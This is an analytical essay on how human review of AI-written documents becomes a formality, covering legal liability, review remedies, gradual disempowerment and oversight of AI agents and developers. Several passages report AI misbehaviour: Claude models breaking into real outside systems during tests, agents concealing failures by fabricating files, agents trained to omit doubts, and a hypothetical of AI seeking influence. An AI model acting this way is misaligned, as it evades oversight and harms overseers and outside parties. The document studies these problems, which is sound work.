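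The closest case Bell discusses is American and concerns advice rather than a summary. The South Korean games publisher Krafton had bought a studio and agreed to pay a further $250 million if the studio did well. When the payment began to look likely, Krafton's chief executive decided the deal was bad. The company's lawyers warned him that dismissing the studio's key employees would not remove the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. He then asked ChatGPT for a strategy and followed almost all of its recommendations.

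The Delaware Court of Chancery found that Krafton had broken the agreement by dismissing those employees without valid cause and taking control of the studio, and ChatGPT's advice was no defence. But the claim was for breach of contract, and the court would presumably have reached the same result if he had thought of the plan himself. People had also correctly warned him, so his position isn't comparable to that of a director whose only source left something out.

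The chief executive deleted his conversations with ChatGPT, but the other side still used the output against him at trial. Bell expects regulators and shareholders to seek such records in future cases. A director's questions to an AI tool would be better evidence than an approval log, because they could show whether she examined a paper closely or asked for three bullet points a minute before the vote.

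Courts have punished lawyers for unchecked AI filings. Those lawyers had signed the documents and owed duties to the court, so their cases are easier to decide than one about a manager who read an AI summary. In August 2026, Maddocks called directors' potential liability for using AI "undeveloped and evolving".

The lack of a ruling doesn't show that the practice is safe. ASIC waited more than three years for judgment in the Star case, which concerned even earlier events. A board that relied on a faulty summary in 2025 might not learn of the mistake for years, and a court might not rule on it until the 2030s. Many disputes will also settle before a judge can address the use of AI.

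### When the decision is about a person

If a company uses AI to decide whom to hire or lend to, European law treats the decision differently depending on whether a person took a real part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. A company may still automate these decisions if a contract makes this necessary, another law allows it or the person explicitly consents. The article does not cover the renewal of a valve contract.

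Article 22 doesn't contain the word "meaningful", but guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 explain that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. This is close to the definition of substantive review. If a manager routinely applies a machine's result without really influencing it, the authorities treat the decision as fully automated, whatever the records show.

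A Dutch appeal court applied this idea to Uber in 2023. Drivers had lost access to the app after Uber's software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but it could not show what the reviewers had contributed. The court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated.

Later that year, the EU's highest court went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even if a person at the lender makes the final decision. An employer that rejects applicants after reading only AI-written summaries might be in a similar position, but a summary leaves more room for judgment than a score, and the court did not rule on summaries.

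Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. But the Act also lets organisations automate more decisions than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, and let them object and have a person intervene.

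Allowing companies to automate decisions may reduce one reason for nominal review. A company barred from automating a decision has an incentive to add a person who clicks "approve". If automation is allowed, the company can admit that a machine decided, and the rejected applicant then at least knows to ask for a person to review the case. That person may not examine it any more carefully than the one who would have clicked "approve".

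Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules address whether a person could intervene, but a capable reviewer with the power to stop the system may still approve everything without reading it.

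The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Whether an office tool that summarizes reports counts as high-risk depends on what the organisation uses it for; a manager's reliance on it is not enough.

Twenty-six Meta workers sued the company in July 2026 over decisions about workers. Meta denies their allegations. The court refused them emergency relief, which does not settle whether the allegations are true.

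### Can a legal duty make people read?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. From research on how people use such tools, he concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies then make flawed systems seem more legitimate than they are, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person overseeing the system. That person can also become a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a system's failures despite having little control over it.

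Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they depend on it. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed two-thirds of the serious errors, which would be an argument against depending on physicians' review alone. But Green's evidence comes mainly from government algorithms that score or classify people, and a board reading a strategy paper is doing something rather different.

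One could reply that a personal duty gives people a reason to read. The valve company's manager skipped the report partly because its errors would affect him so little. If he could have lost his career over them, he might have opened the attachment. Lawyers who sign court filings know that a judge may hold them responsible, so they presumably check more than they otherwise would.

The record of Australian boards is less encouraging. Directors have known since 2011 that a large volume of papers is no excuse, yet 15 years later Lee found that the papers had kept growing. Directors also face little personal risk. According to Mallesons, the Star case was one of only two in over a decade in which ASIC sued the whole board of a large listed company. In *Healey*, Middleton later imposed no fine or ban on the non-executive directors, although his finding must have hurt their reputations.

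Suppose a director found in breach would lose the equivalent of 2,000 hours' work, and one in 10,000 escaped errors leads to such a finding. Her expected loss from each escaped error is then 12 minutes, even less than the manager stood to lose in the checking model, where signing drafts unread saved him time. People often worry more about a rare disaster than this arithmetic implies, but the threat of a lawsuit probably still explains little of the reading directors do. Many read carefully because they take the job seriously.

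A duty may do more good when it falls on someone who can change how the work is done. A board can send back a 700-page pack, postpone a vote or ask for the reasons behind a rating. Green was mostly concerned with officials who have to oversee a tool they didn't choose, often at a pace they didn't set. A stricter duty would give these officials more to fear without giving them more time. The valve company's executive had as much freedom as a board member, and could have asked the analyst to write two pages herself.

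## What makes review more than a formality?

Requiring people to review a document achieves little if they have ten minutes to read 22 pages and no sources to check. Organisations can change those conditions. The best-supported remedy is to show reviewers the evidence for each claim, which made law students faster and more accurate in a controlled study. The evidence is weaker for having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, or answer questions meant to make them think. For some documents, it is better to write less or to admit that nobody will read them.

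### Putting the evidence beside the claim

An American court can issue a default judgment, a ruling without a trial, against someone who doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit. Only 6 per cent of defendants respond in debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff may be the only people who could notice that a claim is too old or lacks documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff spend four minutes on each case, and the files average about 55 pages. The court rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

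Worledge and colleagues worked with the court's judges and attorneys to turn the law into seven requirements, including that the company sued within four years of the last payment. For each requirement, their AI tool retrieves the relevant pages and copies out quotes and tables. The tool then searches the original files for each quote and discards any it can't find. After this check, the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages.

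Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. About half, chosen at random, had the tool. Those students' average accuracy on a requirement was about 94 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the others (a relative gain of 6.0 per cent), and they took 25.9 per cent less time. The tool helped most when students had to find the answer in many pages of evidence. Students with the tool made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance of the debt, but only 5 per cent fewer about whether two court documents asked for the same amounts.

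The tool alone was right about 93 per cent of the time, so the students added roughly one percentage point, which could be chance. They corrected most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. The students also had few serious defects to find. In 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected, students with the tool got nine right and students without it got eight.

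Even the unaided students did far better than the court had. They had a written checklist and more than twice as long per case, and they were taking part in a study. A checklist and six more minutes per case might therefore improve review a good deal without any AI, though the extra time would total 3,000 hours a year for 30,000 cases.

It may be better still to show the evidence and hide the AI's verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and gave them different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, people who saw only its search results and selected quotes were right 79 per cent of the time when its hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71 per cent for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people working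 alone. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict gained more when the verdict was right, but did worse than people working alone when it was wrong. The quotes stopped helping once people had more practice, so a company can't assume that an early gain will last.

Summaries are a poor substitute for quotes. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting of the complaints cut the time needed by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

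A link beside "production at two plants" would have taken the valve company's manager to last year's brochure, and he might have noticed the date. But links lead to sources that support a claim, so he would not have seen the call notes, which contradicted it, unless the tool also searched for contradictions. Setting up such a tool also takes expert work. The court's cases all depend on the same seven requirements, but a supplier report, a policy memo and a strategy paper would each need their own list.

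### Judging before seeing the AI's view

A reviewer who has already formed an opinion may be harder to sway. *DocuEval* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) presents software for evaluating documents such as grant proposals, in which reviewers must finish their own assessment before they can see the AI's. The software then shows both side by side, marks the differences and gives the AI's evidence for each point. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it on a single research paper and did not test whether it makes human reviewers more accurate.

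Results from other settings suggest that judging first helps only partly. In an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final answer. Statistically, the final answers put a weight of 0.55 on the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's, so most experts ended up about halfway between the two. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this made them more accurate, and moved further under time pressure. The freelancers who researched law and surgery also committed to an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, and still grew more confident in its errors.

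Judging first does leave a useful record. If a manager's first rating was "medium" and his final one "low", someone can ask what changed his mind. But he has to do the whole assessment himself, so the AI saves him no time. That is reasonable for a contract with a sole supplier but not for six routine reports in an afternoon.

### Questions that force people to think

Software can also require the user to answer a question before continuing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

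People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts. They accepted significantly fewer than people who considered what might fail, but not significantly fewer than people who just clicked "Proceed". When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The two analyses point in opposite directions, so the experiment is not good evidence that either question is better than no question.

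The study is better evidence about what not to rely on. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but using both did not significantly reduce errors. The assumptions question led the most people to change their rating of the draft, but changing a rating was not reliably associated with better judgment of the draft.

Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and others in which such interruptions did reduce over-reliance, though people found the most effective ones frustrating. The reviewer probably also has to know enough to answer the question. "What does this rating assume about the supplier's plants?" would have been a good question for the analyst, who had heard about the closure. The manager, who hadn't, would have answered that there were two plants and continued the review.

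### Giving people fewer, earlier decisions

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, report a much larger effect from reorganising the work. They had AI agents produce economics studies from four datasets. When the AI did everything, 72 of 100 studies had a critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that the data couldn't support. The number fell to 16 in another 100 runs, where fixed computer code handled the data and statistics and a person made three decisions: which question to study, whether the proposed method could answer it, and whether to publish.

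Human attention explains only part of this, despite the title. A further 80 runs tested the two changes separately and together. With neither change, 70 per cent of runs failed. The failure rate was 45 per cent with human decisions alone, 35 per cent with fixed code alone, and 20 per cent with both. With only 20 runs in each group, the gap between 35 and 45 could easily be chance, but the code seems to have mattered at least as much as the people. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the people spent on their decisions or what they looked at.

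A run also counted as a success if the person refused to approve a flawed study, because the flaw went no further. Expert judges found the method not credible in 35 of the 100 runs with human decisions, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs produced flawed work that didn't count, presumably because someone had stopped it. This fairly measures what reaches the reader, but a person who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero, so anyone who copies the method should also count refusals.

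One unpublished study shows how the parts worked together. The AI proposed to measure how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural residents with city dwellers. A standard test in the code showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, which ruled out the comparison. Early AI drafts played this down, but later AI reviews treated it as a serious defect, and the person in charge declined to publish.

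That person had a specific question to answer, a test result to use and the power to stop the study. The valve company could arrange something similar. Before anyone drafts the report, the executive could list the questions it must answer, such as how many plants make the valves and which production lines the company has audited. Code could copy the delivery figures directly from the records. The analyst would then choose the risk rating herself and write down her reasons.

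### How many clean drafts justify not checking?

Below a certain error rate, checking takes more time than it saves. To find out whether its AI is below that rate, a company has to have someone thoroughly check a random sample of drafts.

If a share *q* of all drafts contain an error, the chance that *k* randomly chosen drafts are all clean is (1 − *q*)^*k*. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *q*, the company needs a sample so large that a rate of *q* would produce a clean result at most 5 per cent of the time:

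(1 − *q*)^*k* ≤ 0.05, so *k* ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3/*q*

The shortcut works because ln 20 is almost exactly 3, and −ln(1 − *q*) is close to *q* when *q* is small. In Lijo's main example the threshold is 0.85 per cent, which requires 352 clean drafts. The table applies the same formula to the meeting notes and the supplier report discussed earlier.

| Document | Time lost to a missed error | Error rate below which checking doesn't pay | Clean audits needed |
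| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes of a routine meeting | 30 minutes | 25% | 11 |
| Lijo's example | 10 hours | 0.85% | 352 |
| Report on a sole supplier | 100 hours | 0.08% | about 3,600 |

A team could audit 11 sets of meeting notes in a day or two and then stop proofreading such notes. At 12 minutes each, 352 drafts would take about 70 hours to audit, which makes sense only for a type of document that the company produces in large numbers. The valve company will never have 3,600 comparable reports on sole suppliers, so it can't use an audit to show that leaving one unread is safe.

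These figures are minimums. An audit that allows one error at the 0.85 per cent threshold needs about 560 drafts. An auditor who finds only a third of errors, as the physicians did with AI-drafted messages, would need to check about 1,060 drafts and find no errors in them. The result also applies only to the kind of document sampled, and a new version of the model may have a different error rate.

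The 140 clean briefs in Lijo's experiment indicate that his drafting model's error rate was below 2.1 per cent. Checking was worthwhile there only at error rates of 4.5 per cent or more, so his reviewers could have skipped those drafts.

### Measuring the reviewers

An audit measures the drafts, so a company has to measure the review step itself to find out whether it catches anything, and people can game every measure.

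| Measure | What it can reveal | How people can game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval time | Reviews too short to be real, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds | Leave the document open during lunch |
| Change rate | Reviewers who never alter anything | Move commas |
| Planted errors | The share of known errors that get past the reviewer | Plant easy errors, or warn colleagues |
| Errors found later | Mistakes that review missed | Record them as new developments |

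A very short approval time can show that a review was nominal, but a longer one doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the document carefully. The students who followed a robot's inspection moved their viewing window over almost the whole circuit board and still missed defects. The rate at which reviewers change drafts is harder to interpret, because some physicians edited an AI draft but left its serious error in place, and a good reviewer should make fewer changes as the drafts improve.

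The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors, because the company then knows what they should have found. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this test for companies that use AI agents to do AI research. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that neither AI monitors nor people catch. According to the proposal, nobody has yet published such a test of the human reviewers who work behind those monitors.

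The score depends heavily on which errors someone plants. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89 per cent of wrong figures taken from another company in the same brief, which left a visible duplicate, but only 44 to 67 per cent of other kinds. A department could therefore raise its score by planting such duplicates. A fair test should also delete information, since the seven errors that no AI system caught in Litvak's benchmark were all deletions. For the supplier report, that would mean cutting the sentence about the two missing audits and seeing whether anyone asks about them.

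A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. Someone must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone acts on the document.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also suggests keeping a record of real errors. For each AI-written output, a company would note what kind of human review it had, what defects it contained, and whether they were found during review, after review but before use, or after use. If most known errors in supplier reports are found after the contract is signed, the review step isn't working. The record leaves out errors that nobody discovers, so it makes review look better than it is.

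### Fewer and shorter documents

None of this helps if there is more text than the reviewer has time to read. The manager had perhaps four hours for six reports that needed an hour each. If each report were four pages long, he could read all six at the same pace in a little over an hour and spend the rest of the afternoon on questions.

A four-page report could leave out any mention of the two missing audits as easily as a summary could. That is less likely if the analyst does the cutting herself, because she has to decide whether they matter. If she has an AI compress the 22 pages, the company has only moved the summary one step earlier.

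A company can also ask for fewer reports, or remove reviewers who add only a signature. I know of no experiment that directly compares how people review short and long workplace reports, so the case for this remedy rests mainly on arithmetic.

### A proof that nobody needs to read

People could safely trust one recent AI-written text even though it was far too long to read. The newsletter Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line per second would take about 197 days without sleep. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician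 Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before it. The hypothesis is that whenever the zeta function, a particular function of complex numbers, equals zero at a point whose real part is between 0 and 1, that real part is exactly 1/2. People have to make sure that the Lean version of this short statement means what mathematicians mean by it, and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. If both are true and the checker works properly, it doesn't matter who wrote the 17 million lines or whether anyone understands them.

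Software can check parts of other documents in a similar way. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a checker that tests research claims against recorded evidence, using a precise specification of what each claim requires. It caught all 553 planted faults, while two AI judges with the same evidence caught 342 and 319. A company could specify, for example, that every delivery figure must match the records, or that no source may be more than six months old, a rule that would have caught the brochure.

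"The supplier is low-risk" has no such specification. Whether it is true depends on how long the factory could run without valves, how likely a flood is and how much risk the executive is willing to take. Even if the company defined "low risk" precisely, a proof checker could confirm only that the rating followed from the inputs. If a brochure listed two plants but one had closed in March, the checker would accept a false rating as correctly derived, because it can't tell whether a plant is still open.

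### Who should read what

A human reader is most useful when an error would have serious consequences, the reader knows something the AI doesn't, and there is still time to change course. The analyst's review meets all three conditions, so she should read her whole report against her notes before she submits it. The executive should read a short version the analyst wrote herself, with the evidence for the few facts the renewal depends on, and ask her what could change the rating.

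The manager's step is harder to justify. If he has worked with the supplier, or can compare the report with the folder, he may well catch something the analyst missed, and the company should give him an hour for the review. If he would only be checking a summary against his memory, the company should take his name off the form.

Software needs to check references, sums and dates, and a person needs to deal with whatever it flags. Routine meeting notes and other low-stakes text don't need a human reviewer once a small audit has found no problems. They should carry a label such as "written by AI, not checked", so that anyone who later wants to base a decision on them knows to check them first.

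## Is this a small-scale case of human oversight of AI becoming a formality?

At the valve company, the executive can still refuse a renewal and the manager can still send a report back, but neither knows enough about the supplier to see a reason to. Nobody decided to stop checking suppliers. Some AI researchers expect the same thing to happen on a much larger scale. They argue that as organisations delegate more work to AI, people will keep the formal authority to approve, change and stop things but lose the knowledge they need to use it, without anyone choosing this outcome.

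Document chains are better evidence of unused knowledge than of lost knowledge. The valve company's analyst knew about the plant closure, but the company didn't use what she knew. The larger claim is that the knowledge will disappear, in governments and whole economies as well as in single firms.

### Two versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that trial and error works best on goals people can measure. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what we can measure and what we care about.

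At first, people can correct a measure when it goes wrong. As the systems become harder to understand, people depend on other measures to check whether the corrections worked. They disagree about how well things are going, and it is never obvious that they should stop. The valve company's approval log is a small example of such a measure. The company wants sound decisions about suppliers, but the log can only count completed reviews.

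Christiano also describes a more dramatic failure, unlike anything in an ordinary document chain. In it, AI systems learn to seek influence, behave well while that serves them, and then fail together in a crisis.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that people have always hired agents who know more than they do, such as doctors and lawyers. He saw nothing in the economic research on these relationships to suggest that the losses from hiring such agents become catastrophic when the agents are smarter. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson found that the models in this research rarely cover agents far more capable than the people they work for, so the research offers little reason for either alarm or comfort.

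Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to do the work.
2. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for that work, and competition penalizes any company or government that holds back.
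3. Systems that need people less have less reason to serve them. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can better afford to ignore workers than one that lives on income tax.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies can use economic power to win favourable laws, for example, so people can't rely on government to repair the economy.

None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent and even lead to human extinction.

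The second step can accidentally remove valuable human reading, as it did at the valve company. Managers there used to read page 14 only because they had to shorten the report, and then software took over the shortening.

One objection is that people can also use AI to defend their interests. Voters and shareholders could ask AI advisers what their governments and companies are doing, and act on the answers. This could make up for much of the lost knowledge, but an adviser can't restore the bargaining power of someone whose work nobody needs. Document chains offer little evidence about bargaining power. The valve company's executive understands its supplier less well than her predecessors did, but she has just as much power to drop the supplier.

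### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. The person using it often has to approve individual steps, so they review actions as well as text.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. People who no longer do the work also lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because better machines leave their operators less prepared for the rare times they must take over.

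Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may then train agents on approvals from tired reviewers. Suppose an agent can present equally good plans either confidently or with a list of doubts. If tired reviewers approve 95 per cent of the confident versions and 85 per cent of those that list doubts, training on approvals will teach the agent to leave out its doubts, even if nobody intends it.

This position paper draws on other people's research, and its evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than its evidence for inattention. Some of the evidence for skill loss comes from users' own accounts. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which doesn't show that they had become worse reviewers. Critics might also say that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user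 to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting to agents is harder.

Some developers have already adapted. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from their own company. The developers rarely watched their agents work. They mostly reviewed the results afterwards, and used four shortcuts:

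- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when the agents agreed, although different AI models tend to overlook the same things.

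But the developers also did a good deal of oversight before the agent started. Some barred it from deleting certain files, worked out a plan with it, or split the task into pieces they could test separately. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that these small tasks explain why live monitoring seemed unnecessary. A company that counted only hours of final review would miss this earlier work.

The developers also reviewed code more closely when the stakes were higher. One let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. Another read every line of serious production code, because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on the developer knowing exactly how it worked. The valve company's analyst might have read page 14 if she had expected colleagues to ask about it. But the developers were experienced and worked at well-resourced firms, so others may do worse. The interviews also can't show how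 anyone oversees an agent on a much longer task.

Approval rates are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. If 7 per cent of the requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 93 per cent, but so would someone who refused 7 per cent at random.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a better use of their attention, as long as they can see the problem.

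### How far the comparison holds

AI developers already have more to review than people can read. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Staff noticed only in August, while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident.

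Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work. An AI reader was therefore the only realistic option, even though the models under investigation were also versions of Claude.

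The reviewers' circumstances are similar in several ways:

| Shared feature | At the valve company | With AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More output than people can read | Six reports in one afternoon, each needing an hour | 481 million transcripts at Anthropic |
| Trust built on past success | The manager has approved many sound reports | Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking |
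| Costs that fall on others | Another department repairs the damage | Outside companies whose systems Claude entered |
| Records that suggest diligence | Three names and three time stamps | A log of approved requests |

However, GMAC's mortgage affidavits had all of these features around 2010, without any AI. The resulting scandal ended in a large settlement, not a permanent loss of control, which is a reason to doubt that nominal review must keep getting worse.

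The comparison is also weaker because most office documents are low-stakes, and people can usually undo the decisions based on them. It is often sensible not to read the notes of a routine meeting, so a survey showing that people skip such checks doesn't predict what they would do with a dangerous system. But high stakes don't guarantee careful reading. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most of the serious errors, and Sullivan & Cromwell filed its flawed motion in a case worth billions.

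In another respect, office documents are an easier case than overseeing an AI that hides its errors. The wrong plant count came from an old brochure and wasn't deliberately put where the manager was unlikely to look. A reviewer who reads a random 30 per cent of a report's pages will come across about 30 per cent of the errors scattered through it. But an AI that wanted to hide an error and could predict which pages she would read could put it on a different page. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but a review process that catches honest mistakes could still miss deliberate ones.

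Companies can also learn from their errors. Deloitte had to return part of its fee, and a rival that keeps two valve suppliers will do better when a plant floods. Competition can therefore reward checking as well as delegation, contrary to the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But it rewards checking only once the damage shows, and until then the company that skips the reading has lower costs.

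By that time, the company may no longer have anyone who can put things right. Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, warns that junior staff who only review a system's recommendations never learn to do the analysis themselves, while the experienced people retire. His test is whether a senior leader could defend a major decision from three years ago under hostile questioning, without documents. Danske Bank failed a similar test during a money-laundering scandal in 2018. The Danish regulator found the bank's decisions so poorly documented that its boards could not answer a number of questions. Shabad's opinion article gives no data on how many companies are losing these skills. If he is right, the valve company's next analyst might not have known that a plant closure mattered.

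### A safety report with a close reader

AI developers also publish documents that other people have to decide whether to trust. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long, which would take about eight and a half hours to read at 22 pages an hour. It includes a section on Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. It also discloses that a gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers, software that screens for dangerous content, went unnoticed for 11 months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

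Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, as low. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but for quite different reasons. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A sign-off would have recorded their agreement but not these reasons. If the reviewers are right, the rating could stop being true as soon as the models improve, even if the safeguards stay just as good.

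They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version alone could not have known this.

This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made minor changes in response to the company's feedback. METR (2026), an earlier review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, also agreed that the risk was very low, but pointed out minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

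METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version said the overall figure plausibly exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public wording was defensible, but it omitted a qualification, much as the executive's summary omitted the two missing audits.

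Readers still have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

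The reviews show that METR can find serious weaknesses and publish them, which is more than most office reviewers do. But Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority to make Anthropic hold back a model, so its reading doesn't fully meet the definition of substantive review. The valve company's executive, by contrast, could have stopped the renewal but didn't know of a reason to.

### If organisations change slowly

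Arguments like Kulveit and colleagues' assume that organisations will hand over work quickly once AI can do it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

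This gives people more time to notice problems and respond. Kapoor and colleagues also describe institutions as a source of stability, though one that needs serious reform. Close reading can still provide some of that stability. When Kapoor's team had AI agents write research papers as a test, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The team sees a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks, and rating a supplier's risk is closer to the open-ended kind.

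But review slows things down only if somebody does it. A clinical trial takes years because researchers have to give people the drug and see what happens, whereas the manager's approval took minutes because he read one page. If more reviews become a formality, companies can start acting on AI output much faster without changing any job titles or procedures, and anyone studying only their formal rules would miss the change.

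Slow organisational change could make the problem worse for a while. The analyst could start drafting with AI on her own, and the manager could start summarizing with it the same afternoon, but giving reviewers more time, asking for shorter reports or removing a pointless approval requires a company decision. Writing is therefore likely to speed up before anyone redesigns the review.

*Organization Science* adapted by appointing more editors, but few of the companies in Deloitte's survey expected anyone to check the AI output their directors use.

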